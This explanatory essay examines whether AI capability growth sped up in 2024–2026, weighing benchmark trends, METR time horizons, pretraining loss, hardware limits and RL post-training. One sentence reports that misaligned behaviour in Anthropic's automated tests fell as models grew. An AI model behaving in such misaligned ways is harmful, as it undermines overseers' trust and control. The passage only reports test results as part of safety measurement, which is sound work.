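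| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | Above the old line by a similar jump to Mythos Preview's |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | First Opus model above the old line, ratios unchanged |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | Above the old line, on roughly the trend since Mythos Preview |

The first two scores come from a smaller set of 11 benchmarks, so they are not comparable with the other three. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a score of 158.3 on that smaller set.

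Anthropic took the score of Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as a sign that capability was improving at a roughly constant rate. If capability had jumped once and then returned to its old rate, each record-setting model would sit the same distance above the old trend line, whereas a steeper slope would make that distance keep growing. At a slope ratio of 1.86, it would have grown by about 2.3 points in the two months between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The margin of error on either model's score is larger than that, so the Mythos 5 result is not enough to distinguish a single jump from a steeper slope.

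In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic saw no further change in slope but called the picture inconclusive. By the time of Mythos 5.1, it was also referring to "early signs of potential acceleration" described in its August risk report. However, its scores for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were almost identical, so the released models alone look like one step up followed by a pause.

### One step or a steeper line

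Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed several indicators in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, soon after the launch of Mythos Preview. He accepted that the model seemed to represent about six months of progress in two months, and considered four explanations. The jump could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Anthropic might have raised its training compute by an amount that it can't keep repeating. Models might have acquired general skills that make ever longer tasks easier. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd found the first two most plausible, and under either, growth would return to its earlier pace.

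Public scores give some support to the idea that Anthropic was catching up. In Epoch AI's data, Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November 2025, four points behind Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier. Anthropic's slope ratio uses only Claude models, so it rises when the company closes a gap with competitors, even if the industry as a whole is moving no faster.

Some people have gone further and argued that Mythos Preview was on trend for the whole industry, citing a chart by Ramez Naam that places it on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI had not tested the model. Naam had converted Anthropic's own AECI scores to that scale, as a reader pointed out to Todd. The chart is useful for comparing Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google, but it isn't a second measurement.

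Revenue has a similar problem. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth in the total can accelerate even if no company speeds up, because the faster-growing companies make up a rising share of it. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Todd thought the real test would come once Anthropic had most of the revenue and could no longer grow by taking customers from OpenAI.

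The price of renting AI chips was another hint of faster progress. It had been falling about 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months, as one would expect if each chip were doing more valuable work. Todd could not tell whether this was the start of a trend or a brief effect of popular new coding tools.

Todd also predicted that if the AECI jump was real, Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon would be around six hours. METR measured about four, though it tested an early and apparently weaker version. Todd's other test was whether the next one or two major releases would be above trend. Mythos 5 was above trend on Anthropic's scale, which makes a fluke less likely but leaves open whether there was a single step.

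The main reply to the single-step view relies on models that Anthropic has not released. The newsletter writer Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one step at Mythos and no other change. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But Zvi argues that this reading fails once internal models are included. Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more in its card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7-fold in its card for a Haiku model. METR, which saw internal data, estimated about 1.9-fold. In November Anthropic nevertheless judged that its new Mythos 5.2 did not meet the company's threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. Zvi disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

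Internal models are better evidence than a single release because they add points to the later trend line. But a company may finish a model months before releasing it, so the recent slope will look too steep if a chart dates older models by release and newer ones by completion. METR's more basic caveat, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, was that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks.

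### Success rates, realism and human times

Many objections to METR's graph concern what a time horizon means and have little effect on estimates of how fast horizons are growing, because an error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. An error creates a false speed-up only if it lengthens recent models' horizons by a larger factor than older models'.

In May 2026, METR's figure for Mythos Preview alarmed many people online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He argued that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph only at that rate, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if a model has to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. He also pointed out that the graph covers only software tasks, and predicted that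 Mythos would complete under 20% of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online freelance work.

A reader of the article replied that a tool that works half the time is very useful to a researcher who checks every result and discards the bad ones, but would be a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers. The choice of threshold matters much less for the rate of growth. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon as long as the steepness β stays the same, so a higher threshold would shorten the horizons but leave their doubling time roughly unchanged. The restriction to software is a more serious limit, because the graph can't show whether progress on other kinds of work has sped up.

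In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Nathan Witkin criticized the tasks used to measure time horizons. A program scores every task, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and nobody else is working in the environment. Kwa and colleagues had rated their tasks for "messiness" to capture such differences from real work, and no model they tested succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. That would have made the horizons much shorter, but it would change the trend only if models were improving at a different rate on messy tasks, and Witkin gives no evidence about that.

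Witkin also points out that models may have seen the answers to some tasks, which could affect the measured rate of growth. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 task families in the largest part of METR's original suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. If newer models had memorized more of these, their horizons would be inflated more than those of older models. But memorization is unlikely to explain the speed-up of 2024, because most models' horizons changed little when METR left out the public tasks. Opus 4.6 was the exception, though METR found no sign that it had memorized the answers.

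The second point concerns how long the tasks take humans. For these times, METR relied on about three people per task, whom it found mainly through its employees' contacts and paid $50 to $100 an hour. Witkin objects that hourly pay gives people a reason to work slowly. If they slowed down more on long tasks than on short ones, the horizons of recent models would be overestimated and growth would look faster than it was.

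But METR also paid everyone who completed a task a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average completion time, and paid the fastest person a further bonus of the full rate times that average. On a task that takes four hours on average, working an extra hour earns one hour's pay but risks a bonus worth four. Slowing down therefore increases expected pay only if it lowers the chance of finishing first by less than 25 percentage points. The small number of people is a better-founded worry, since it makes the time estimates for every long task noisier.

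### Whether capability has a scale

Showing that growth has sped up requires an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement everywhere, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale, so scores on any measure can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

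Whether capability growth appears to have sped up depends on the scale used to measure it. The time horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If hours measured capability directly, that step would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings, one step among many. Neither scale is objectively correct. The ECI has the same problem, though less obviously, because the spacing of its scores depends on Epoch AI's assumption that the score on every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve as ability rises. According to Lewis, Epoch AI maintains that the ECI is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is.

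The objection has less force against a sudden break. Let *y* be a score that changes with time, and let *f* be any smooth conversion to another scale that keeps models in the same order. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dt}f(y) = f'(y)\,\frac{dy}{dt}$$

Because *y* is the same immediately before and after a break, *f*′(*y*) is too, and it cancels when one slope is divided by the other. If the growth rate suddenly doubles on one scale, it therefore doubles on all of them. A gradual acceleration, however, can become a straight line when we take logarithms. So Lewis's argument undermines claims that progress is exponential or "superexponential" much more than claims that something changed in 2024.

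Lewis therefore separately attributes the 2024 change of slope to the tests. METR's original suite combined 66 very short tasks, each a single action of a few seconds, with longer tasks that need many actions in a row. A model that completes each action 90% of the time completes a chain of ten 35% of the time. Raising the rate per action to 95% raises the rate for the chain to 60%, so a five-point gain on single actions becomes a 25-point gain on the chain. Total scores start to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where models finish the short tasks and begin on the long ones, so steady progress could produce a bend there.

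The ECI may similarly have shifted toward the strengths of reasoning models just as these models arrived. Many new benchmarks appeared around 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and Lewis found that on average they separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. If the index did shift, its agreement with METR's horizons means little, because both would have the same flaw. WeirdML, where progress did not speed up, is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply.

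Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The ECI's method is supposed to allow for differences in sharpness, and the same data would appear if AI progress had really sped up and the method had worked. Epoch AI's explanation of the WeirdML results, that RL had not targeted that kind of problem, fits equally well. Benchmarks that have stayed unchanged since well before 2024 and were never too easy or too hard could distinguish the two accounts, but Epoch AI says the shortage of benchmarks with such a wide range is the main limit on its study.

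Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad alternative because people care about money directly. Todd prefers revenue because it is hard to game. But a dollar total can also grow faster for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI progress, as the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic shows.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam compared benchmark forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, models completed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for researchers' unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the models' tools. Forecasts that convert ECI scores into METR-style horizons gave roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which were 33 and 41 times too long.

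Part of this gap arises because METR defines task length by timing people who are new to a project. Naam accepts that this could explain a factor of up to ten, but notes that the gaps are larger. After a tenfold adjustment, the OpenAI gap would still be about threefold, which the messiness of real work could explain. Reading "16 hours" as a prediction of what an AI can do unaided inside a company would be badly wrong, however fast the number is growing.

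Naam also claims that between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted, so the gap widened. This is harder to explain by differences in definition, since a constant factor between the two measures would leave their growth rates equal. One possible reply is that staff give agents harder work as the agents improve, which holds down the measured success rate.

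OpenAI's figures at lower success rates also suggest faster growth. Its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. In October, their odds of success fell by a factor of about 1.6 each time task length doubled. If the odds fell at the same rate in March, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold in seven months, doubling about every three months. With a steeper decline, like the ones METR usually finds, the doubling time would be nearly five months. The first estimate is close to METR's trend since 2024, and the second is close to its trend since 2023.

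The two results can both be true if most of the remaining failures on short tasks are ones a better model can't prevent. If 10% of requests were impossible as written, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and even a perfect agent couldn't reach 95%. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, but the 80% horizon depends heavily on how many there are.

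## The case for larger and better pretrained models

Benchmark scores, time horizons and success rates measure finished models, so they can't show which stage of training improved. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models, from GPT-3.5 to a model it had not yet released. In the accompanying essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later training mostly draws them out. If so, the models of 2026 most likely beat the old trend because their base models improved.

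### From compression to ability

Pachocki's argument starts from the fact that a model that predicts text can also compress it, by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code for a token with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits long, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1% takes nearly seven. The average number of bits per token is the model's loss divided by ln 2, which is about 0.69. A model with a loss of 0.99 could compress a million tokens of unfamiliar source code into 1.43 million bits, and one with a loss of 0.76 could compress them into 1.10 million.

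To compress text better, a network has to learn more than grammar. It soon learns easy regularities such as spelling and indentation, and many of its remaining errors are on tokens that depend on what the text means. For example, to reliably predict the correct output stated in a programmer's test, a model has to work out what the tested function does.

In Pachocki's simplified picture of AI development, a company builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then uses prompting, fine-tuning or RL to bring out abilities the model already has. Pachocki concedes that new algorithms can blur these stages, but says OpenAI can still separate creating a model from the later work on particular skills.

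The evidence is a series of abilities that appeared as loss fell. GPT-2 set a record for loss on the text datasets of its day and was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For later models, OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. The table shows the loss levels Pachocki gives, with the equivalent code length and the average probability (geometric mean) that a model gives to the right token:

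| Loss | Bits per token | Probability of right token | What appeared, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 1.43 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 1.31 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 1.15 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 1.10 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
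| 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.98 to 1.01 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The mathematics result is the most striking of these. OpenAI had tested its models on unsolved problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions arrived one after another in a single chat thread. Targeted mathematics training could have produced the same jump, but Pachocki (2026) had written in *An Alien Mind* two months earlier that OpenAI was not prioritizing mathematics research, although it thought extra focus would make its models better at it.

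The last row is an extrapolation. Pachocki expects something new there because the drop from 0.76 to the middle of that window is 0.07, nearly as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki doesn't know what it will be, and says nobody could have told in advance which abilities would appear at the earlier levels either. Zvi quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point, that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale.

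Equal drops in loss may also become more valuable over time. Even a perfect model couldn't predict all text exactly, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 15% of the avoidable loss if the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.30, and 44% if it were 0.60. Pachocki therefore expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, while each small drop brings a larger gain in intelligence.

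### Why loss fell faster in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the faster rate, a company would need five or six months to get from a loss of 0.76 to Pachocki's next window, compared with about three years at the older rate.

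In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. OpenAI doesn't separate research from compute, so its explanation supports the case for better pretraining but doesn't show how much larger the runs were. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki plays down this distinction, describing new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling, because algorithmic progress tends to come to those with access to compute.

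In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, machine-learning researcher and author Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining never stopped improving models and only became unfashionable. But he would like to see the same plot against training compute instead of dates, which would show how much of the fall in OpenAI's figure came from larger runs. He also expects some gains to come from dull work such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix. Extra code would especially lower OpenAI's figure, since the test text is code.

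Anthropic's figures, published on 4 December, show a similar recent fall in loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than the other two, and its overall capability score was well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Pachocki, who works at a rival company, would predict that lower loss and higher capability go together in this way. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also accepts part of the premise. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, although it doesn't reflect what RL adds.

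### Chips that can run a large model

Anyone who argues that larger and better base models are so valuable has to explain why companies' largest models had stopped growing by 2024. In December of that year, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that Google had not released a new model in its largest size for a year, and that Anthropic had quietly dropped its promise to release Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024. Press reports said that recent large training runs had disappointed all the leading companies.

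Those who think pretraining had only paused argue that one limit was the number of chips available for training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the autumn of 2025, calculates that a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would need some 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about three months. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of the earlier A100 chips for three months, and the H100 is about three times as good. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips of all kinds at the start of 2025. Even a run of 10^27 operations would have tied up around half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips to answer users and run experiments.

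For a time, reasoning models gave companies gains similar to those from larger pretraining runs at a tiny fraction of the cost. Epoch AI cites this to explain why OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But post-training runs then grew until they cost nearly as much as pretraining, and new data centers came online, including OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Transformer reported that several researchers therefore expected pretraining to start growing again, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, described pretraining as "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

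The other limit was the memory of the machines that run a finished model. To produce each token, the chips read the model's weights from fast memory and pass intermediate results to one another, which works best when all the weights fit on a group of chips with very fast links. A standard server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of fast memory. A model with five trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs five terabytes for the weights plus room for users' conversations, so it would have to be spread over at least eight such servers with much slower links between them. Nvidia's newer racks join 72 chips and hold 14 terabytes or more, and comparable systems from Google and Amazon hold six to eight terabytes.

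According to this argument, there were not enough of these machines to serve models with several trillion weights until late 2025, and at first only Google and Anthropic had enough. OpenAI depended on Nvidia and had to wait until 2026. Even larger training sites and Google systems that hold about 50 terabytes were also due in 2026, and these would allow another increase in model size. From these delivery dates alone, one would expect a pause in 2024 and 2025 followed by a jump in 2026.

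The memory limit also affects post-training. In RL, the model generates a huge number of attempts, so a model that is slow and expensive to run is also slow and expensive to train this way. GPT-4.5 may have disappointed in February 2025 because OpenAI couldn't yet afford to give its strong base model the RL that its smaller models received. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, became one of OpenAI's leading models even though its base model, according to Zvi, had a loss similar to GPT-4.5's.

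The companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so the hardware argument rests on estimates. Memory limits also make large models expensive to run, but not impossible. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has served a model from groups of 320 chips spread over 40 ordinary servers. The timing doesn't fit perfectly either, because You's forecast put the next run of 10^27 operations in 2027, after the 2026 models had already beaten the trend.

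More compute doesn't guarantee a better model, either. Transformer reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result without the algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. This doesn't contradict Pachocki, whose claim is about how well a base model predicts text, regardless of how its developer achieved that.

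### How large is Mythos?

Claude Mythos Preview is the best available test of the argument that larger models explain the faster improvement, because it scored above Anthropic's old trend line and was apparently a larger model. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so the evidence is indirect.

In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed internal documents, including a draft announcement of a fourth tier of Claude models above Opus. Zvi's *AI #162* relays Anthropic's statement that Mythos was very expensive for the company to serve. The forecaster Peter Wildeford concluded that Mythos was probably "a larger pre-train with similar post-training", though it wasn't obvious how much the extra pretraining compute would help.

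The prices are consistent with this. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) listed both models, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Son Mühür's *Claude Mythos ile Anthropic en güçlü model sınıfını herkese açmaya hazırlanıyor*, a Turkish news report, gives half those prices for Opus 4.8, $5 and $25. But price is only a rough guide to size, since a company can also charge more for a better product. Comparisons across years are especially misleading. In 2024, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, more than it now charges for the Mythos class, although the newer model is very probably larger.

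The closest thing to a confirmation comes from Kaplan's December 2026 article. According to a Chinese summary of it, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, misaligned behavior in Anthropic's automated tests fell as the pretrained models got larger, from Haiku 5.5 through Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. That ordering makes Fable, a Mythos-class model, the largest of the four.

A larger network doesn't necessarily require a much larger training run. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had guessed that Anthropic trained Mythos with about 10^27 operations. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, has since said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. McCandlish did not name the exceptions, so Mythos Preview could be one of them. It could also be large without having used an unusual amount of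 compute, because in many modern networks each token passes through only a small share of the weights. A developer can therefore increase the number of weights, and the memory needed to serve the model, without increasing the training operations in proportion.

Anthropic credits human research for the gains in Mythos Preview that it can identify, but has not published the details. The research could have improved pretraining, post-training or both. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis from the weeks after the launch, combines Anthropic's account with Greenblatt's guess and concludes that the jump may not be repeated. If Anthropic moved to a larger model size once, the new tier should start above the old trend and then improve at roughly the old pace, while models in the older tiers should stay on the old trend.

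The next releases mostly matched this pattern. Opus 4.7 was on the old trend line, and Mythos 5 was about as far above it as Mythos Preview had been. But Opus 5, from the smaller tier, then scored as high as Mythos 5. If size alone explained the faster improvement, a smaller model should not have caught up so soon.

One precedent could reconcile the two. Understanding AI reported that, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Anthropic had in fact finished Claude 3.5 Opus and the model performed well, but Anthropic used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers instead of selling it. A large model can therefore improve a smaller one through post-training. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it trained Opus 5 this way. If it did, the gain would come partly from the large base model and partly from the training that passed on its abilities.

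### Does ability follow loss or the calendar?

The main objection to Pachocki's thresholds is that nearly everything about AI improves over time. Loss has fallen since 2022 and abilities have risen, but someone could pair the same abilities with falling chip prices or the size of OpenAI's staff and get an equally neat table. Zvi doesn't doubt Pachocki's account of the mathematics results, but points out that it doesn't establish that lower loss caused them.

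Comparing models released around the same time removes most of this problem. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored about four points lower on the AECI. Opus 4.8 was newer still, but also weaker than Mythos Preview overall. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* reports that Mythos Preview scored 77.8 and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on fixing real problems in large software projects. The two were nearly tied on graduate-level science questions, at 94.5 and 93.6. The largest gap was in hacking. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview produced a complete working exploit for 70.8% of the targets in a Firefox test, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

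A larger base model can explain why an older model beat a newer one from the same company, while the passage of time can't. The unevenness also fits Pachocki's idea that some abilities appear abruptly. The comparison would be conclusive only if Anthropic had given both models the same post-training, and it has not said whether it did.

Zvi observes that OpenAI's base models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. OpenAI's finished models improved enormously in those years, so post-training and other progress over that time were clearly enough to raise ability without a better base model.

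The cybersecurity threshold is less well supported than the mathematics one. Pachocki says transformative ability in cybersecurity requires a loss below 0.8. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, according to IT之家, and GPT-5.5's was similar. Yet R&D World reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured GPT-5.5 at 71.4% on its expert hacking tasks and Mythos Preview at 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. In another test, GPT-5.5 wrote 22 working attacks on operating-system kernels to Mythos Preview's 12, though Mythos led overall. GPT-5.5 thus came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, even though GPT-5.5's base model was still well short of Pachocki's threshold.

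A fairer test would be to predict in advance which abilities should appear at a given loss. Pachocki has named the next loss level but not the abilities to look for, so nearly any impressive result between 0.68 and 0.70 would seem to confirm the forecast. Microsoft's models may provide a better test. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its own MAI-2 base model on the same text with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, which it considers in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If base models set the limit, the two companies should be able to build finished models of similar strength from them. If Microsoft's finished models stay far behind after comparable post-training, something that loss doesn't measure must matter a great deal.

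### What this view grants to reasoning

Pachocki, who helped create reasoning models, accepts that they are important. In mid-2023, an OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced the company it could scale up their training. He describes this work as unlocking pretrained models' existing ability to form their own chains of thought. GPT-4 could already reason usefully when prompted to write out its steps, and he says this was why OpenAI trained the ability directly. He also lists reasoning among the weaknesses of loss as a measure, because it greatly increases what a model can do without improving its loss.

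Raschka similarly argues that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the scaffold lets it apply what it knows.

The base model may limit what RL can achieve, because RL makes successful attempts more likely and so needs the model to succeed occasionally. Suppose two base models each make 64 attempts at a hard problem. One that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has a 0.6% chance of producing at least one correct solution, while one that succeeds once in 100 tries has a 47% chance. A user might not notice any difference, since both nearly always fail, but RL can improve the second model quickly and the first hardly at all. Developers can loosen this limit by starting with easier problems or giving partial credit.

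A better base model should also help when a model doesn't write out its reasoning. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models have become much smarter in that setting as pretraining improved. This is some of the most direct support for the pretraining explanation, since long written reasoning can't account for the gain. But OpenAI gave no figures, and those models had also been through post-training.

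Reasoning could still explain the speed-up of 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. But Pachocki's data give a reason to expect a different cause in 2026, when loss began to fall quickly again. By then OpenAI could also apply several years of RL experience to each new base model, and a better base model makes every attempt during RL more likely to succeed.

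## The case for post-training

OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the time horizon of its finished models grew from a few minutes to about six hours. People who credit post-training attribute this growth to RL. They argue that RL taught models to work through a problem in many steps and check the result, which made it worth letting them reason for much longer when answering.

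### How a pass mark trains a model

*MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report from Microsoft AI, describes the process in unusual detail. Microsoft pretrained the base model on 30 trillion tokens and tried to exclude AI-written text, so that the model would have no reasoning from other AI models to copy when RL began.

RL needs many tasks that a program can check. Microsoft collected more than five million questions with known answers from textbooks, academic papers, forums and competition archives. For software engineering, it started from 102 million pull requests, which are proposed code changes on GitHub. It kept those that fixed a reported problem and came with tests, rebuilt each project as it stood before the fix, and threw out tasks with unreliable tests. That left about 266,000 tasks. The model gets the old code and a description of the problem, and must make the failing tests pass without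 breaking any that already passed.

For each problem, the current model first makes 16 attempts. If 1 to 12 succeed, it makes 128. A program scores each attempt, usually as a pass or a fail, then subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose 32 of the 128 attempts pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The training program then adjusts the weights to make every token in the successful attempts more probable and every token in the failed ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. The cycle then repeats with the updated model and new problems for thousands of steps.

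If every attempt at a problem passes or every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing, so Microsoft skips such problems. As a model improves, it starts to solve some problems that it used to fail every time. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon report on post-training an open model, describes this as an automatic curriculum.

Microsoft doesn't show the model how to reason. It limits each attempt to 8,000 tokens at first and doubles the limit in stages to 128,000. For most of the training, long attempts lose a little of their reward, mainly on easy problems. Reasoning gets longer anyway, presumably because longer attempts at hard problems succeed more often. Most of the compute goes into producing attempts, and in Microsoft's largest run, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips did only that.

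### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Microsoft compared the reasoning of weaker and stronger versions of its model. On an American mathematics competition problem whose answer is the sum of three numbers, the weaker version guessed candidates from figures in the question and answered 704. The stronger version derived four candidates, tested each against the problem's conditions, rejected one and gave the correct answer, 240. On software tasks, the weaker version read through its own changes and declared the work finished, while the stronger one ran unit tests. Microsoft picked these examples, so they don't show how common these behaviors are.

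Such habits matter more on longer tasks. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and that the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors. If a single unrepaired error ruins the task, the chance of success is

$$P = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

With an error rate of 5% per step, the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time depends heavily on *r*:

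| Share of errors repaired | Success on one step | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 14 |
| 50% | 97.5% | 27 |
| 80% | 99% | 69 |
| 90% | 99.5% | 138 |

The agent makes just as many mistakes in the last row as in the first. On a test of one-step questions, it would gain less than five points, while its horizon would grow tenfold. RL that teaches error correction should therefore affect METR's measure much more than scores on short questions. The formula exaggerates the effect, however, because METR finds that real success rates fall more slowly with task length than the formula predicts.

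Chang and colleagues saw a similar change when they trained their model to search the web. Early in training, when the model used its tools more than 45 times in an attempt, it was usually lost. During the run, the number of these long attempts rose from 49 to 133 and their success rate rose from 24% to 43%, so the number that succeeded rose from about 12 to about 57.

RL also makes models more reliable on problems they already solve some of the time. When Chang and colleagues trained their model on programming contests, its success rate per attempt rose from 68.6% to 75.9%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose only from 85.1% to 87.4%. Pachocki could take this as support for the view that pretraining creates abilities and later training draws them out. But METR measures success across all of a model's attempts, so greater reliability alone lengthens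 its time horizon.

### Cheap gains from a small base

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), pretraining typically took about 100 times as much compute as post-training, so tripling post-training compute added far less to the total than tripling pretraining compute. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

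Epoch AI illustrates this with rough costs for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Tripling the first would cost another $400 million, and tripling the second would cost another $4 million. An extra dollar therefore bought about 100 times as much improvement in post-training. More generally, if capability rises with the logarithm of pretraining compute *P* and of post-training compute *R*, with weights *a* and *b*, the advantage of post-training per extra dollar is

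$$\frac{b/R}{a/P} = \frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{P}{R}$$

The advantage is very large when *R* is tiny, and it falls in inverse proportion to *R*. When the two budgets are equal, the advantage is just the ratio of the weights.

Epoch AI also estimates that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In the GPT-4.5 example, a run costing $22 million would match one costing $202 million. Epoch AI calls this estimate rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. GPT-5, the best-known case, scored 13 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4.5.

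Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pretraining, the total would grow as follows:

| Month | Post-training compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.01 | |
| 4 | 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 8 | 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
| 12 | 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% |

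The first hundredfold increase in post-training only doubles the total, while the next tenfold increase multiplies it by more than five.

Capability could therefore improve faster in 2024 and 2025 even though training runs grew slowly. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its training compute. If time horizons doubled every three and a half months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about 11 times longer than on the old trend, which is an extra two years of progress at the old pace. On this argument, developers gained those two years with little extra training compute.

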